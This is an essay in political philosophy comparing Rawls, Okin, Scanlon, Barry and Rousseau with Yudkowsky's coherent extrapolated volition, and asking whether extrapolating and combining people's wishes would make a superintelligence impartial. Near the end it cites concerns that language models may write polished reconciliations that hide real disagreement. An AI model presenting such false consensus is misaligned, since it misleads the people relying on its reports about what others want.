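Okin was partly defending Rawls against other feminists. Iris Marion Young and Seyla Benhabib had objected that his impartial standpoint erases the differences between people. In *Justice and Gender*, Okin (2004) replies that such critics mistake the description of the parties for a theory of the self, when the original position is a device for reasoning. The parties do not know who they are, but they know they may turn out to be very different from one another.

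Rawls's best answer to Okin is to distinguish the parties from the people who imagine them. A party needs to know what it is like to be a labourer or a single mother, but she does not need to care about them. A confidence trickster, for example, needs a good deal of empathy to work out what will frighten his victims, but he does not wish them well. Self-interest gives a party good reason to find out what each position is like, because she might have to live in it. Rawls also makes this easier by letting her compare shares of primary goods instead of whole lives.

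Okin is right, however, that a real person needs some motive to reason from the original position. Self-interest will seldom persuade someone who knows he is rich to reason as though he might be poor. For Rawls, the motive is a sense of justice, which he treats as less demanding than a love of mankind. Someone might reason this way because he thinks he owes it to others, without feeling any particular warmth towards them.

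Jaggar raises two further difficulties for Okin's reading. First, feminists such as Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings meant by "care" a response to the directly perceived needs of particular people, which is very different from a general concern for everyone. Okin's argument therefore does not show that justice is compatible with care in their sense. Second, if readers must think their way into every kind of life, the original position is no longer simple. They have to sort endless human variety into types and decide which types are worst off, and the original position has no rule for doing this. This removes some of the advantage Rawls claimed over Perry, because Rawls preferred the veil largely for its simplicity and clarity.

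### Knowing who one is

T. M. Scanlon drops the veil of ignorance without replacing it with benevolence. In his essay in the Sen and Williams collection, he proposes that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement. Scanlon's parties know who they are and have their own interests to protect, but each also wants to find principles that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject.

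The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Scanlon's test with that of Rawls, who looks for principles that everyone would agree to. Scanlon asks about rejection because some unusually generous people would willingly bear severe hardship for the greater good. It would not be unreasonable of them to do so, but it would not be unreasonable to refuse either, and for Scanlon that is enough to put the principle in doubt if an alternative would spare everyone such hardship. The labourer who loves the others as himself votes to let the landowner keep the rent. Scanlon's test protects him from his own generosity, because it depends on whether he could reasonably have refused.

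Scanlon accuses Harsanyi of confusing the question of whether everyone could reasonably accept a principle with the question of which principle a self-interested person would choose if he had an equal chance of being anyone. The labourer living on 10 can object that nobody would have less than 30 if everyone shared the rent, and telling him that the average is higher without sharing does not answer his objection. Scanlon thinks Rawls makes the same mistake when he lets one party's prudent choice stand for everyone's agreement. He adds that most of Rawls's arguments work at least as well without this step. For instance, Rawls asks whether people could live up to an agreement that demanded great sacrifices, and anyone can ask this about a principle without pretending not to know who they are.

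Scanlon's test does not automatically favor the worst-off person. The landowner would lose 50 so that two others could gain 20 each, and that loss also counts. Scanlon would have us compare how badly off each person would be in absolute terms and how much each stands to lose, but he offers no formula for doing so.

Rawls can repeat, in reply to proposals like Scanlon's, that full information and unanimity together settle very little. Scanlon doubts that the veil does much better, and he expects less definite results from moral argument than Rawls does. A greater worry is that people who know their own positions will judge reasonableness in their own favour. A landowner may sincerely believe that nobody could reasonably ask him to give up half of what he has. Scanlon recognises this tendency and recommends correcting it by imagining that one does not know one's position. So he keeps the veil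 as a check on people's judgment, though he denies that it explains what makes a principle right.

The British political philosopher Brian Barry adopted Scanlon's test as an account of justice in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). Barry distinguished impartial rules from impartial behaviour. A rule that lets parents spend their money on their own children may be one that nobody could reasonably reject, even though parents who follow it favour their own children. Impartial institutions therefore do not require citizens to care equally about everyone. Barry also argued that no view of the good life is certain enough to justify imposing it on people who reject it. This argument would stop a believer from imposing his faith only if he accepted that he might be wrong about it. Rawls does not need the believer to doubt his faith, because the parties behind the veil do not know which faith they hold.

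### What a superintelligence could compute

Coherent extrapolated volition resembles Perry's proposal in relying on what better-informed people would want. It includes good will only to the extent that people wish to be kinder than they are. Yudkowsky considers extrapolating compassion but not hatred, and decides against it. He argues that the judgment that compassion is better than hatred comes from human minds, so the extrapolation should include it without the programmers having to guess which emotions are good. He admits that if only a fifth of humanity turned out to care about kindness, the rest might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm the voters themselves.

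Rawls's main objection to combining knowledge with benevolence was that no theorist could work out the result. CEV gives this work to a superintelligence, which would model each person's mind in as much detail as it needed. If such a machine is possible, it would answer the objection about information. It could also estimate how strong each person's benevolence is, so Perry's missing number would become a fact to discover.

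Yudkowsky thinks the computation might fail because a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be a person, and a ban on such models would limit the accuracy of its predictions. He hopes that the wishes of billions will be easier to predict than the wishes of one person. For example, a machine might predict with 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree to something, without being able to predict any particular person's answer.

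Rawls's other reason for the veil is that people who know their own advantages will agree on terms that reflect them. Computing power does not solve this problem, because a perfect prediction of a biased agreement would reproduce the bias. Enough good will would remove the bias, but CEV does not guarantee that people will have enough.

More computing power does not help with conflicting loves either. A superintelligence might know how much the mother loves each of her children, and what each would lose without the kidney, and still predict that she would be torn. Yudkowsky responds by requiring coherence, so his AI, like fully informed parties who must be unanimous, may settle only a few cases. This matters less for Yudkowsky, who mainly wants emergency help and a chance for humankind to choose a better procedure, than it did for Rawls, who needed principles for a whole society.

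The labourer's case is harder for CEV. Suppose that, after extrapolation, he and the craftsman care about the landowner as much as about themselves. All three now want the owners to keep the rent, so their wishes cohere and the AI has grounds to act on them. Even if the AI has measured everyone's benevolence correctly, that does not settle whether the labourer's generosity is a good reason to leave him with 10. Rawls's parties would not know that they were generous, and Scanlon would ask whether the labourer could reasonably refuse.

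## What extrapolation does to a person's partial wishes

CEV would act on what the landowner, the craftsman and the labourer want after extrapolation. Many of the wishes they start with are partial. People want things for themselves, they want more for their own children than for other people's, and they want their nation or faith to do well. If extrapolation weakened such wishes, some of CEV's impartiality would come from changes in each person's wishes, before the AI combined them with anyone else's.

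### What Fred still wants

In Yudkowsky's example of the two boxes, Fred asked for box A only because he wrongly believed it held the diamond, so he would no longer want box A if he knew the truth. Yudkowsky adds that Fred would look back and wish he had chosen differently, which makes Fred's own attitudes the standard for correcting him.

Fred's wish for the diamond doesn't change. If his sister wants it too, knowing which box to open only helps him get it before she does. Extrapolation removes a wish when the person's other wishes, better informed, give grounds for rejecting it, and Fred has no wish for his sister to have the diamond.

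Rawls uses a similar idealization in section 64 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he defines a person's good by the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts. He does not expect reflection to make these plans noble or even sensible. In section 65 he imagines a clever man who earns his living solving mathematical problems and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If the man can enjoy nothing else, Rawls accepts that counting grass is his good. Rawls relies on the veil of ignorance for impartiality, not on reflection.

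### Spread, muddle and distance

An AI that extrapolates people's wishes has to judge how far to trust the results. Yudkowsky proposes three measures for this, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace. Two of these are spread, which is unpredictability, and muddle, which is self-contradiction. Your volition about bananas is spread if you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one tomorrow and nobody can predict more than that. It is muddled if you would refuse a banana if you had one and complain indignantly if you did not. Fred's volition is muddled if he refuses even to discuss the possibility that the diamond is in box B, but would still be indignant to find box A empty.

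Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps towards it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained it. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can grasp. He would not want an AI to respond by filling people's lives with cheesecake, though he might let it stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

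A wish can do well on all three measures and still be partial. A mother's wish for her son to flourish is about as predictable, consistent and easy to explain to her as any wish could be. It might take years of argument before she cared as much about other people's sons, if she ever did, so that wish would be at a greater distance.

Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, and thinks that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A short extrapolation from 1800 would have kept a good deal of racial partiality, even in people who opposed slavery. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate further, far enough to discover which of our normal practices will one day horrify us as slavery does now, perhaps including keeping chimpanzees in cages. But the further the AI extrapolates,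 the less the people it is extrapolating could recognize the result as their own.

### Knowing more and thinking faster

Some partial wishes rest on mistakes, and the first of Yudkowsky's idealizing steps, "knew more", corrects those mistakes. Arbital's example is someone who campaigns to ban green shoes and believes he does it out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, but if both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists, their wishes might converge to some degree. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives but is inclined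 to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away.

These examples show how knowledge could reduce partiality, but in each the writer has stipulated a person who would change. Denny already cares somewhat about strangers, and a vivid picture of their lives strengthens that concern. Johnny and Abir might stop believing in their gods but stay loyal to the people they grew up praying with. Carlsmith also has a more general doubt, in the spirit of Hume, that if your current knowledge doesn't determine what to want for its own sake, complete knowledge won't either. The landowner could learn exactly what it is like to live on 10 and still prefer to keep his 100.

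Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, report the view of Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not universal benevolence, which suggests that learning about our origins should weaken selfishness in particular. If you learned that someone had given you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, the belief might still be true, but you would have lost your reason for holding it. Natural selection works like the pill, because it would have made us favour ourselves whether or not we ought to. It would hardly have made us care equally about everyone, so learning about our origins does not count against benevolence.

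Dale and Saad call the standing of such arguments extremely controversial, and some philosophers think that evolution undercuts all moral values, including benevolence. Even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, their argument may not move many people. It gives people a reason to doubt that their own interests matter more, but many selfish people do not believe this and simply want things for themselves. A mother who learns why evolution made her love her son will probably go on loving him.

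The second step, "thought faster", also covers thinking better. In Yudkowsky's example, you plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought you would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. You would still want the banana for yourself, and more thought helps selfish plans as much as generous ones.

Thinking can also change what people want, by raising arguments they have not considered. Arbital's example is a man who wants revenge on the Capulet family until somebody has a long talk with him about what revenge does to civilizations. Considering such arguments would probably end many feuds, because revenge often harms the avenger's own side more than it helps.

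Arguments from consistency are less reliable. Carlsmith's Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. These three opinions are inconsistent. Singer, who made the comparison famous, hoped that people like Giovanni would decide that buying the suit is wrong. Giovanni would instead keep buying suits and decide that there must be a morally relevant difference.

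### Fred and Steve

The third step supposes that we "were more the people we wished we were", and it is the most promising of the four for reducing partiality. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An AI that reads Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to one day become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that he will stop believing in celestial beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, though he counts this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

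Yudkowsky uses "humane" to mean what human beings wish they were, as opposed to what they are. He also suggests that if people could routinely edit their own minds, we would think of Fred's regret about the murder much as we think of his regret about the empty box.

The argument about Fred relies on his ideal of himself, not on what Steve wants, so a different ideal would lead to a different result. Suppose Fred's clan is at war with Steve's, and Fred thinks that killing enemies is a duty. He feels sorry for Steve and is ashamed of it. He wishes he were braver and could kill without hesitating, so this time extrapolation strengthens his wish to kill. When the AI combined everybody's wishes, Steve's volition would oppose the killing, but Fred's no longer would.

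Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is in a similar position. Huck has helped Jim escape from slavery, believes this was wrong, and sets out to turn him in. When sympathy stops him, he blames himself for being weak. If Huck were more the person he wished he were, and nothing else about him changed, he would betray Jim. Learning more about slavery would probably change his ideal, so the first step might prevent the third from having this result, though it might not in other cases.

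Carlsmith asks why a person's wishes about their wishes should override the wishes they are about. In his example, Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she did not have it. Both are only desires, so it is not obvious why an idealized Harriet should keep the second and lose the first. One answer is that Harriet disowns her sadism, whereas the sadism does not involve any judgment about her scruples. That answer seems to work for Harriet, but it would also let Huck's conscience overrule his sympathy.

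People's wishes about themselves often support their partial attachments, too. Muehlhauser and Helm describe Ryan, who no longer desires his wife after a brain injury and wishes that he did. They also describe Anthony, a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others as most people apparently do. If both men became more like the people they wish they were, Anthony would care more about people in general and Ryan would care more about his wife. Parents often wish they were more patient with their children, but hardly any wish they loved them less. Extrapolating people this way would probably weaken hatred in many of them, because many are ashamed of hating, but it would leave love of one's own about as strong as before or make it stronger.

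Zealots are a harder case, because their ideals are usually more partial than their conduct. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a forum post, points out that a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian may treat their neighbours much the same. They differ more in how they vote, and most of all in how they would redesign the universe. The post argues that the third step would bring out these ideals, so people would agree less the further the AI extrapolated them.

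A commenter replied that the AI would replace the Christian's expectations with its own, so that she foresaw concretely what it would be like to live in the world she was asking for. In the commenter's view, it would not simply tell her that God does not exist and model her screaming at it. This is a good reply where zeal depends on a false picture of paradise. A Marxist who foresaw shortages and secret police might well want something else. Some zealots, however, would see their ideal world accurately, including what it would do to unbelievers, and still want it. The commenter was also unsure how much weight to give a person's stated decisions and how much to give their urges, which matters a great deal in Huck's case.

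### Growing up together

Yudkowsky's fourth step supposes that we "had grown up farther together". People's lives include other people, so he does not want to extrapolate the person you would become if you made every decision alone in a padded cell. He also hopes to capture the social forces that make people nicer. Muehlhauser and Helm call this provision "especially vulnerable" to the question of which way of extrapolating values is right, and why.

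Growing up together can widen people's sympathies or narrow them, depending on who grows up with whom and on what terms, which the phrase "farther together" leaves open. Many people lose a prejudice when they work beside someone from the group they were prejudiced against. But people mostly grow up among others like themselves, and a group that talks mainly to itself may become more loyal and more hostile to outsiders. Yudkowsky elsewhere mentions the hatred between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, many of whom grew up only a few streets apart.

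The extrapolated people could leave out influences they thought badly of. Yudkowsky's example is that the AI need not search out the most appealing trash-talk television show. But they might keep group loyalty, because loyal people tend to regard loyalty as a virtue. They might instead leave out propaganda against their own side.

Another social force is the competition for status. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Wei Dai published by the research organisation Forethought, discusses how status games distort morally important decisions. Dai is a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a series of brief posts, he writes that the vast majority of people are playing status games and do not care about working out what is right by careful philosophical reasoning. If he is right, giving people more time to argue with each other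 might produce cleverer ways of seeking status, and a group could admire its most partisan members most.

Self-knowledge might remove some partial wishes. Carlsmith's character Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. Many people are surely like Betty. Others would discover the same motive in themselves and not mind, because they think winning their community's respect is a good reason to support its causes.

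### The egoist's novel

Carlsmith gives an example in which reflection could make a person less altruistic, contrary to the usual hope. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. You are an altruist, and you discover that it would do the same to you. Should your extrapolated self have read it? You would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and say afterwards that it had opened your eyes. Carlsmith argues that neither verdict can settle the matter, because people would approve of many different processes after going through them.

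Yudkowsky's essay suggests a reply. He holds that extrapolation must start from your present judgment and build on it, and that your volition should take into account only those parts of you that you would want it to. Under this rule, the altruist can probably exclude the novel's effects. But an egoist could use the same rule to exclude an equally honest novel that made its readers care about everyone. Suppose a selfish man has no wish to be less selfish, likes what he finds when he examines himself, and makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. Extrapolation would leave him selfish and make him better at serving his own interests.

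Real people are seldom fully consistent, and the order in which they experience things may affect who they become. Someone who reads a novel at twenty may become a different person from someone who reads it at fifty, after raising children and losing friends. Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that order matters even for people who eventually learn everything. If so, the AI would find several extrapolated selves for the same person, some more partial than others, and would have to record their disagreement as spread.

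Yudkowsky thinks most people probably yearn to be better. The wish looks culturally universal to him, although he admits he is relying on intuition and calls the reasoning worthless. He may well be right, but a wish to be better does not have to be a wish to be impartial. People also want to be better fathers, braver soldiers and more devout believers.

### Partial wishes in a rich world

Partiality would do less damage if people already had everything they wanted for themselves. A landowner with more food, space and medical care than he can use loses nothing when the labourer has plenty, so he can care mainly about himself and still not object to sharing. Most of the world's resources would then go to whatever people want for reasons other than self-interest.

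Whether selfish wants would run out in this way is an open question, which Forethought has also discussed on its podcast. People in rich countries are many times richer than their ancestors, yet they still spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends. This is some evidence that wants grow with wealth. It is not decisive, because even the rich lack things they badly want, such as a much longer life, which an advanced AI might supply.

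Wealth cannot satisfy every selfish want, however. If two people each want to be the most admired person in the city, no amount of money will satisfy both. The same problem arises when people want their children to do better than other people's, or their nation to be the greatest. Zeal has no obvious limit either. A selfish person can live in only so many houses, but someone who wants the whole universe to share his faith could use any amount of wealth to spread it.

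## Coherence as a source of impartiality

Extrapolation would probably leave most people with partial wishes, such as wanting their own children or their own faith to do well. CEV's impartiality would then depend largely on the requirement that the AI act only where people's wishes cohere. Yudkowsky's essay gives rules for judging coherence, and a comparison with laser light that explains why kind wishes might cohere when selfish ones do not.

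### The rules of 2004

According to Yudkowsky, coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as they support their wishes with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. Coherence is therefore not a majority vote, and in his example, 10 per cent of humanity with a strong, clear preference might counter 60 per cent with a minor, muddled one.

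Yudkowsky adds that it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Suppose 60 people each want something with a strength of 1, and 10 people oppose it. If the AI subtracts opposition from support, the 10 must each oppose it with a strength of 6 to cancel the wish. If opposition counts double, a strength of 3 is enough.

The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Modest agreement would justify banning one nerve gas, because the ban rules out only a small fraction of possible futures. Making everyone speak Esperanto would need near-unanimous agreement, because it would confine humankind to a small fraction of them. Spread, muddle and distance weaken the case for requiring something faster than the case for forbidding it. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should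 leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

### Why Yudkowsky withdrew the rules

Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky realized that he had been confusing CEV as a place for people to live with CEV as an initial dynamic, a process for finding out what people want to replace it with. Rules that might suit a place to live could, in an initial dynamic, make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace, because any large improvement would need more agreement than people were likely to reach.

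He said he would want to live in a world that required compromise over rules, but not over the rules for making rules. If people have to compromise on how to get rid of compromise, they will hardly ever get rid of it. Poland's parliament had this problem in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when a single deputy could veto any law, including one to abolish the veto. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to use it. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, in a session where it did not apply.

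Yudkowsky therefore made the rules optional, allowing them in the initial dynamic only if they did not clog it, but he left the old text in the essay. The AI would still look for coherence, but a strong enough win might now rewrite the whole procedure, which weakens a minority's protection against a united majority. According to Arbital, strong minorities would probably still be able to block things. For example, a small group of vegans could stop cruelty to animals, because few other people would care much about being cruel.

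### Gandhi, King and laser light

Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would not force people's volitions to cohere, and that it might find that humankind did not want anything coherent. He still expected some agreement, partly because better information and clearer thinking settle many disputes, and partly because hatreds cancel. In his example, the Catholics and Protestants of Belfast hate each other, so their hatreds cancel. Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes add up, like light waves in a laser, which are in step and reinforce each other.

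Yudkowsky used this comparison to explain why wishes might cohere. It also suggests an argument that the result would be impartial:

1. Selfish and sectarian wishes name different beneficiaries, so they oppose one another.
2. Wishes for everyone's good share an object, so they add up.
3. The AI acts only on wishes that add up.
4. So the AI acts for everyone's good, which favours nobody in particular.

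Suppose the landowner, the craftsman and the labourer each want all the rent with a strength of 3, and oppose giving it to anyone else just as strongly. Each also wants the village to have a doctor, with a strength of 1.

| Proposal | Landowner | Craftsman | Labourer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the rent goes to the landowner | +3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| All the rent goes to the craftsman | −3 | +3 | −3 | −3 |
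| All the rent goes to the labourer | −3 | −3 | +3 | −3 |
| The village gets a doctor | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |

Each of the three men cares three times as much about the rent as about the doctor, yet only the doctor has a positive total. The men know who they are, and none is especially kind. If the argument worked in general, CEV would be impartial without a veil of ignorance or much benevolence.

### Rousseau's arithmetic

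Jean-Jacques Rousseau relied on a similar cancellation. Yudkowsky's essay does not mention him, so this comparison is an interpretation, not a claim about influence. In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau distinguishes the will of all, a sum of private wills, from the general will, which considers only the common interest. If one takes away from the private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", the general will remains as the sum of the differences.

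*Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) explains the passage with the example of a road that a community has to pay for. Each citizen would like to use the road without paying, but would also accept a fair share of the cost. Jones proposes that she alone ride free, and everyone else votes against her. Perez proposes the same for himself and also loses. The fair division remains because it is everyone's second choice.

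This works only if nobody forms a coalition. If most citizens could agree to free-ride on the rest, they would win. Rousseau warned that when citizens form factions, there are only as many votes as there are factions, and if one faction outweighs all the others, the opinion that prevails is a private one. In a footnote, he quotes the Marquis d'Argenson's remark that two particular interests come to agree by opposing a third. He wanted no factions or, failing that, many of about equal size.

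The number of independent interests affects how far they cancel out. Suppose 10,000 people face a yes-or-no question, and each person's private interest is equally likely to favour either side. If these interests are all independent, the typical surplus on one side is the square root of 10,000, or 100. If the people instead belong to equal, independent factions whose members share an interest, the typical surplus is 10,000 divided by the square root of the number of factions. Suppose everyone also wants the answer that is better for the public, but only a fifth as strongly as they want their own way. Together, these weaker preferences carry as much weight as 2,000 private interests.

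| Number of factions | Typical surplus of private interest | Total wish for the public good |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (everyone separate) | 100 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2,000 |

The public good usually decides the outcome when there are a hundred factions, but private interest usually outweighs it when there are only four. The public then gets the better answer only if private interest happens to favour the same side.

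CEV is also vulnerable to factions. Yudkowsky's AI would treat each person's volition as separate, but a million people who want the same thing for their nation would affect the total as a bloc vote does. Rousseau wanted each citizen to "think only his own thoughts" when the assembly voted, whereas Yudkowsky supposes that people "had grown up farther together", which would give them time to form loyalties as well as to outgrow them.

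Scholars disagree about whether Rousseau meant the general will to be whatever a proper vote produces or a common good that exists independently of the vote. Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, argues that it needs both, because a will consists of an idea of the good together with a way of deciding how to act on it. Hatch points out that, for Rousseau, counting votes reveals the general will only while the majority still has the general will's characteristics. This condition also matters for CEV, because cancelling private wishes can uncover a weak concern for the common good but not create one.

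### Disagreeing about everyone's good

Wishes for everyone's good do not always add up, because people who want to benefit the same people can still ask for different things. A Catholic missionary and a Muslim missionary may both sincerely want to save every soul on Earth, yet oppose each other as firmly as any two selfish people. Gandhi and B. R. Ambedkar both wanted to end untouchability, but they disagreed about whether India's untouchables should have separate electorates. Ambedkar, who led the untouchables and had been born one, wanted them, while Gandhi fasted in 1932 to stop the British from granting them.

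People with similar ideals may even find it harder to agree than people with different ones. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably make a better bargain with Claudia than with Bob, because no single act of worship can honor both gods.

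A weaker version of the argument can meet this objection. If the missionaries' wishes about religion cancel, only what both want for everyone remains, such as food and medicine, and acting on that would favour neither faith. But this depends on the two sides being roughly balanced. If one faith has many more followers, those followers' kind wishes could add up to a result that everyone else would regard as conquest.

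### What goodwill is about

If the AI cancelled all private wishes and kept only people's love for everyone, it would have nothing to act on, just as Rawls's group of perfect altruists had nothing to vote for. Love for others becomes a wish for something specific only when those others have needs or wishes of their own. Gandhi's love for the labourer, for example, leads him to wish the labourer bread only because the labourer is hungry.

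So when private wishes oppose each other, they cancel at most each person's claim to come before the others. What people want for themselves remains as what everyone, out of goodwill, wants for them. Rousseau seems to have understood it this way. *The Social Contract* explains that people constantly want the happiness of each because everyone thinks of himself as he votes for all. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* concludes that Rousseau's voters need no veil of ignorance, and have to know their own interests to judge what is good for everyone.

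This repair makes the argument more plausible but changes what it shows. The villagers may want a doctor because each might fall ill, without any goodwill toward the others. The AI would then be following interests that happen to coincide, and its choice would be impartial only as long as everyone's interests coincided. If there were not enough for everyone, goodwill would leave the AI in the same position as the mother with one kidney to give.

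### When nothing coheres

When wishes conflict, the AI leaves matters alone. This can favour some people over others, even though it sounds impartial. Suppose the landowner now keeps the rent, and the craftsman and the labourer want to share it. The landowner objects strongly, nothing coheres, and he goes on receiving 100 while the labourer gets 10. If sharing had been the custom, the same disagreement would have left the labourer with 30. The three men have the same wishes in both cases, so the difference comes only from the custom in place when the AI arrived. If coherence were easier to counter than to create, this effect would be stronger, because the landowner could keep his advantage with a weaker objection.

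Yudkowsky could reply that the AI is not the only way to change the village. He wanted CEV to give emergency help and leave other decisions to people, who could still vote for land reform. But emergency help might change the balance between the three men. Nearly everybody would want the AI to prevent killing, so that wish would cohere and the AI would act on it. The landowner would then no longer have to fear an uprising, and that fear may have been his main reason for considering reform.

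Arbital considers how to help two people who want different juices when you can bring only one kind. You look for a juice they would both like. If there isn't one, you find a juice that one of them likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and flip a coin or something similar to decide who wins. A coin toss is impartial in a way that existing property is not, but few people would let one decide who gets their land. A commenter on the page imagines becoming dictator of the world and wanting not to be a jerk. People would justifiably object whether the dictator redistributed everything equally or did nothing, and the commenter sees no simple account of which is right.

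Whether anything coheres also depends on how the AI looks for agreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes this point about Rousseau's general will, which, like the group decisions Baum describes, depends on how one asks people what they want and combines their answers. If the procedure found no coherence, Yudkowsky would let it try again by extrapolating to a different distance or changing the order of the steps. He limited it to a few variations and wanted it to accept an adequate one instead of searching for the best. If they all failed, the AI should conclude that humankind does not want anything in the relevant sense. These limits are sensible because a procedure allowed unlimited variations would eventually find a version of humankind that agreed about something.

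### Whether people would agree after reflection

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people, in reasonably good conditions, would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. They grant that people who disagree about much else value health, wealth and autonomy, but argue that these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them and turns to what they want for its own sake. For example, someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that satisfied preferences matter both want to cure malaria now. With enough power over the world, the first might fill it with undifferentiated bliss, which the second would find almost worthless.

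They add that some of today's agreement comes from pressure. In 1890, after years of pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, which most Mormons now disapprove of. People may also agree partly because they have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set out from the same place in any direction will still be close together after ten metres, but probably far apart after a hundred miles.

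The picture of the walkers illustrates disagreement without giving a reason to expect it, because two people heading for the same mountain get closer as they walk. We also need to know whether reflection would lead people to the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the prospects for convergence are poor whether or not there are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. If there are, the truth may strike most people as so alien that they would not want to act on it even after learning it. If there are not, people reflect from different starting points and by different methods, and have little reason to arrive at the same view. Even two people who both came to believe in maximizing pleasure would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had.

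This is a serious argument, but it sets a higher standard than CEV needs. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask for enough agreement to bring about a future nearly as good as possible, while Yudkowsky mainly wanted emergency help. Their own account supports him on that point, since people with different values may write similar lists of improvements and disagree only about items further down. The *better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an online discussion of the essays, contrasts people who want the future to stay recognizably human with people who hope for radically different successors. Both groups want to avoid an obvious AI catastrophe, though they may disagree deeply about what should come next.

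Yudkowsky's extrapolated people also reflect together, so they may influence one another and end up with more similar views than if each had reflected alone. This helps coherence more than impartiality. If the larger groups wore down the smaller ones, as the US government wore down the Mormons, the final agreement would reflect the larger groups' power.

If people do not converge, they might still bargain. In Forethought's example, most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wants to maximize total happiness. The majority could have the whole Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. An AI that looked for coherence might act on such a package because everyone would prefer it to no agreement, even though no single part of it had general support. But each group would be getting something for itself, and how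 much it got would depend on the resources it started with and on what would happen if the talks failed. Any impartiality in the package would therefore not come from selfish wishes cancelling out.

### The objection to a hidden common goal

Other critics think that looking for agreement is the wrong approach. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a society has some deep, perhaps hidden, objective and that all its disagreements are really misunderstandings. They cite Yudkowsky's essay as an example of this idea. In their view, societies work because people have ways of resolving conflicts, even when nobody can argue the disagreements away. They worry that trying to align everyone may mean one group imposing its values on the others.

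The criticism does not quite fit Yudkowsky's position, because he thought it quite unlikely that a single theory would unify everyone's morality, and he allowed for finding no coherent wishes. It has more force against the hope that what coheres will be substantial. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) calls the assumption behind that hope the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which says roughly that reasonable people who talked for long enough under good conditions would agree. The paper compares it with Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace without contradiction. It adopts the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a patchwork quilt whose pieces do not have to match. The comparison with geometry shows that one can do without the assumption, but not that the assumption is false.

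Facts alone would not always produce agreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that people sometimes disagree partly about which facts matter, and argues that such conflicts should stay visible. An AI could also mistake smooth wording for coherence. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that language models may write polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, or fall back on safe abstractions that don't say whose interests must yield. For example, the landowner and the labourer both want fairness, but an AI that reported this as a coherent wish would still not know who should get the rent.

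Agreement on means may be more robust than agreement on ends. *Position* argues that accuracy, honesty and competence help almost any set of goals to succeed. People who disagree about religion can likewise agree on courts and elections, so CEV might cohere on the kind of conflict resolution that Leibo and colleagues recommend. Arbital gives a similar example of two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's figure, but both can accept one that works out the mass from the evidence.

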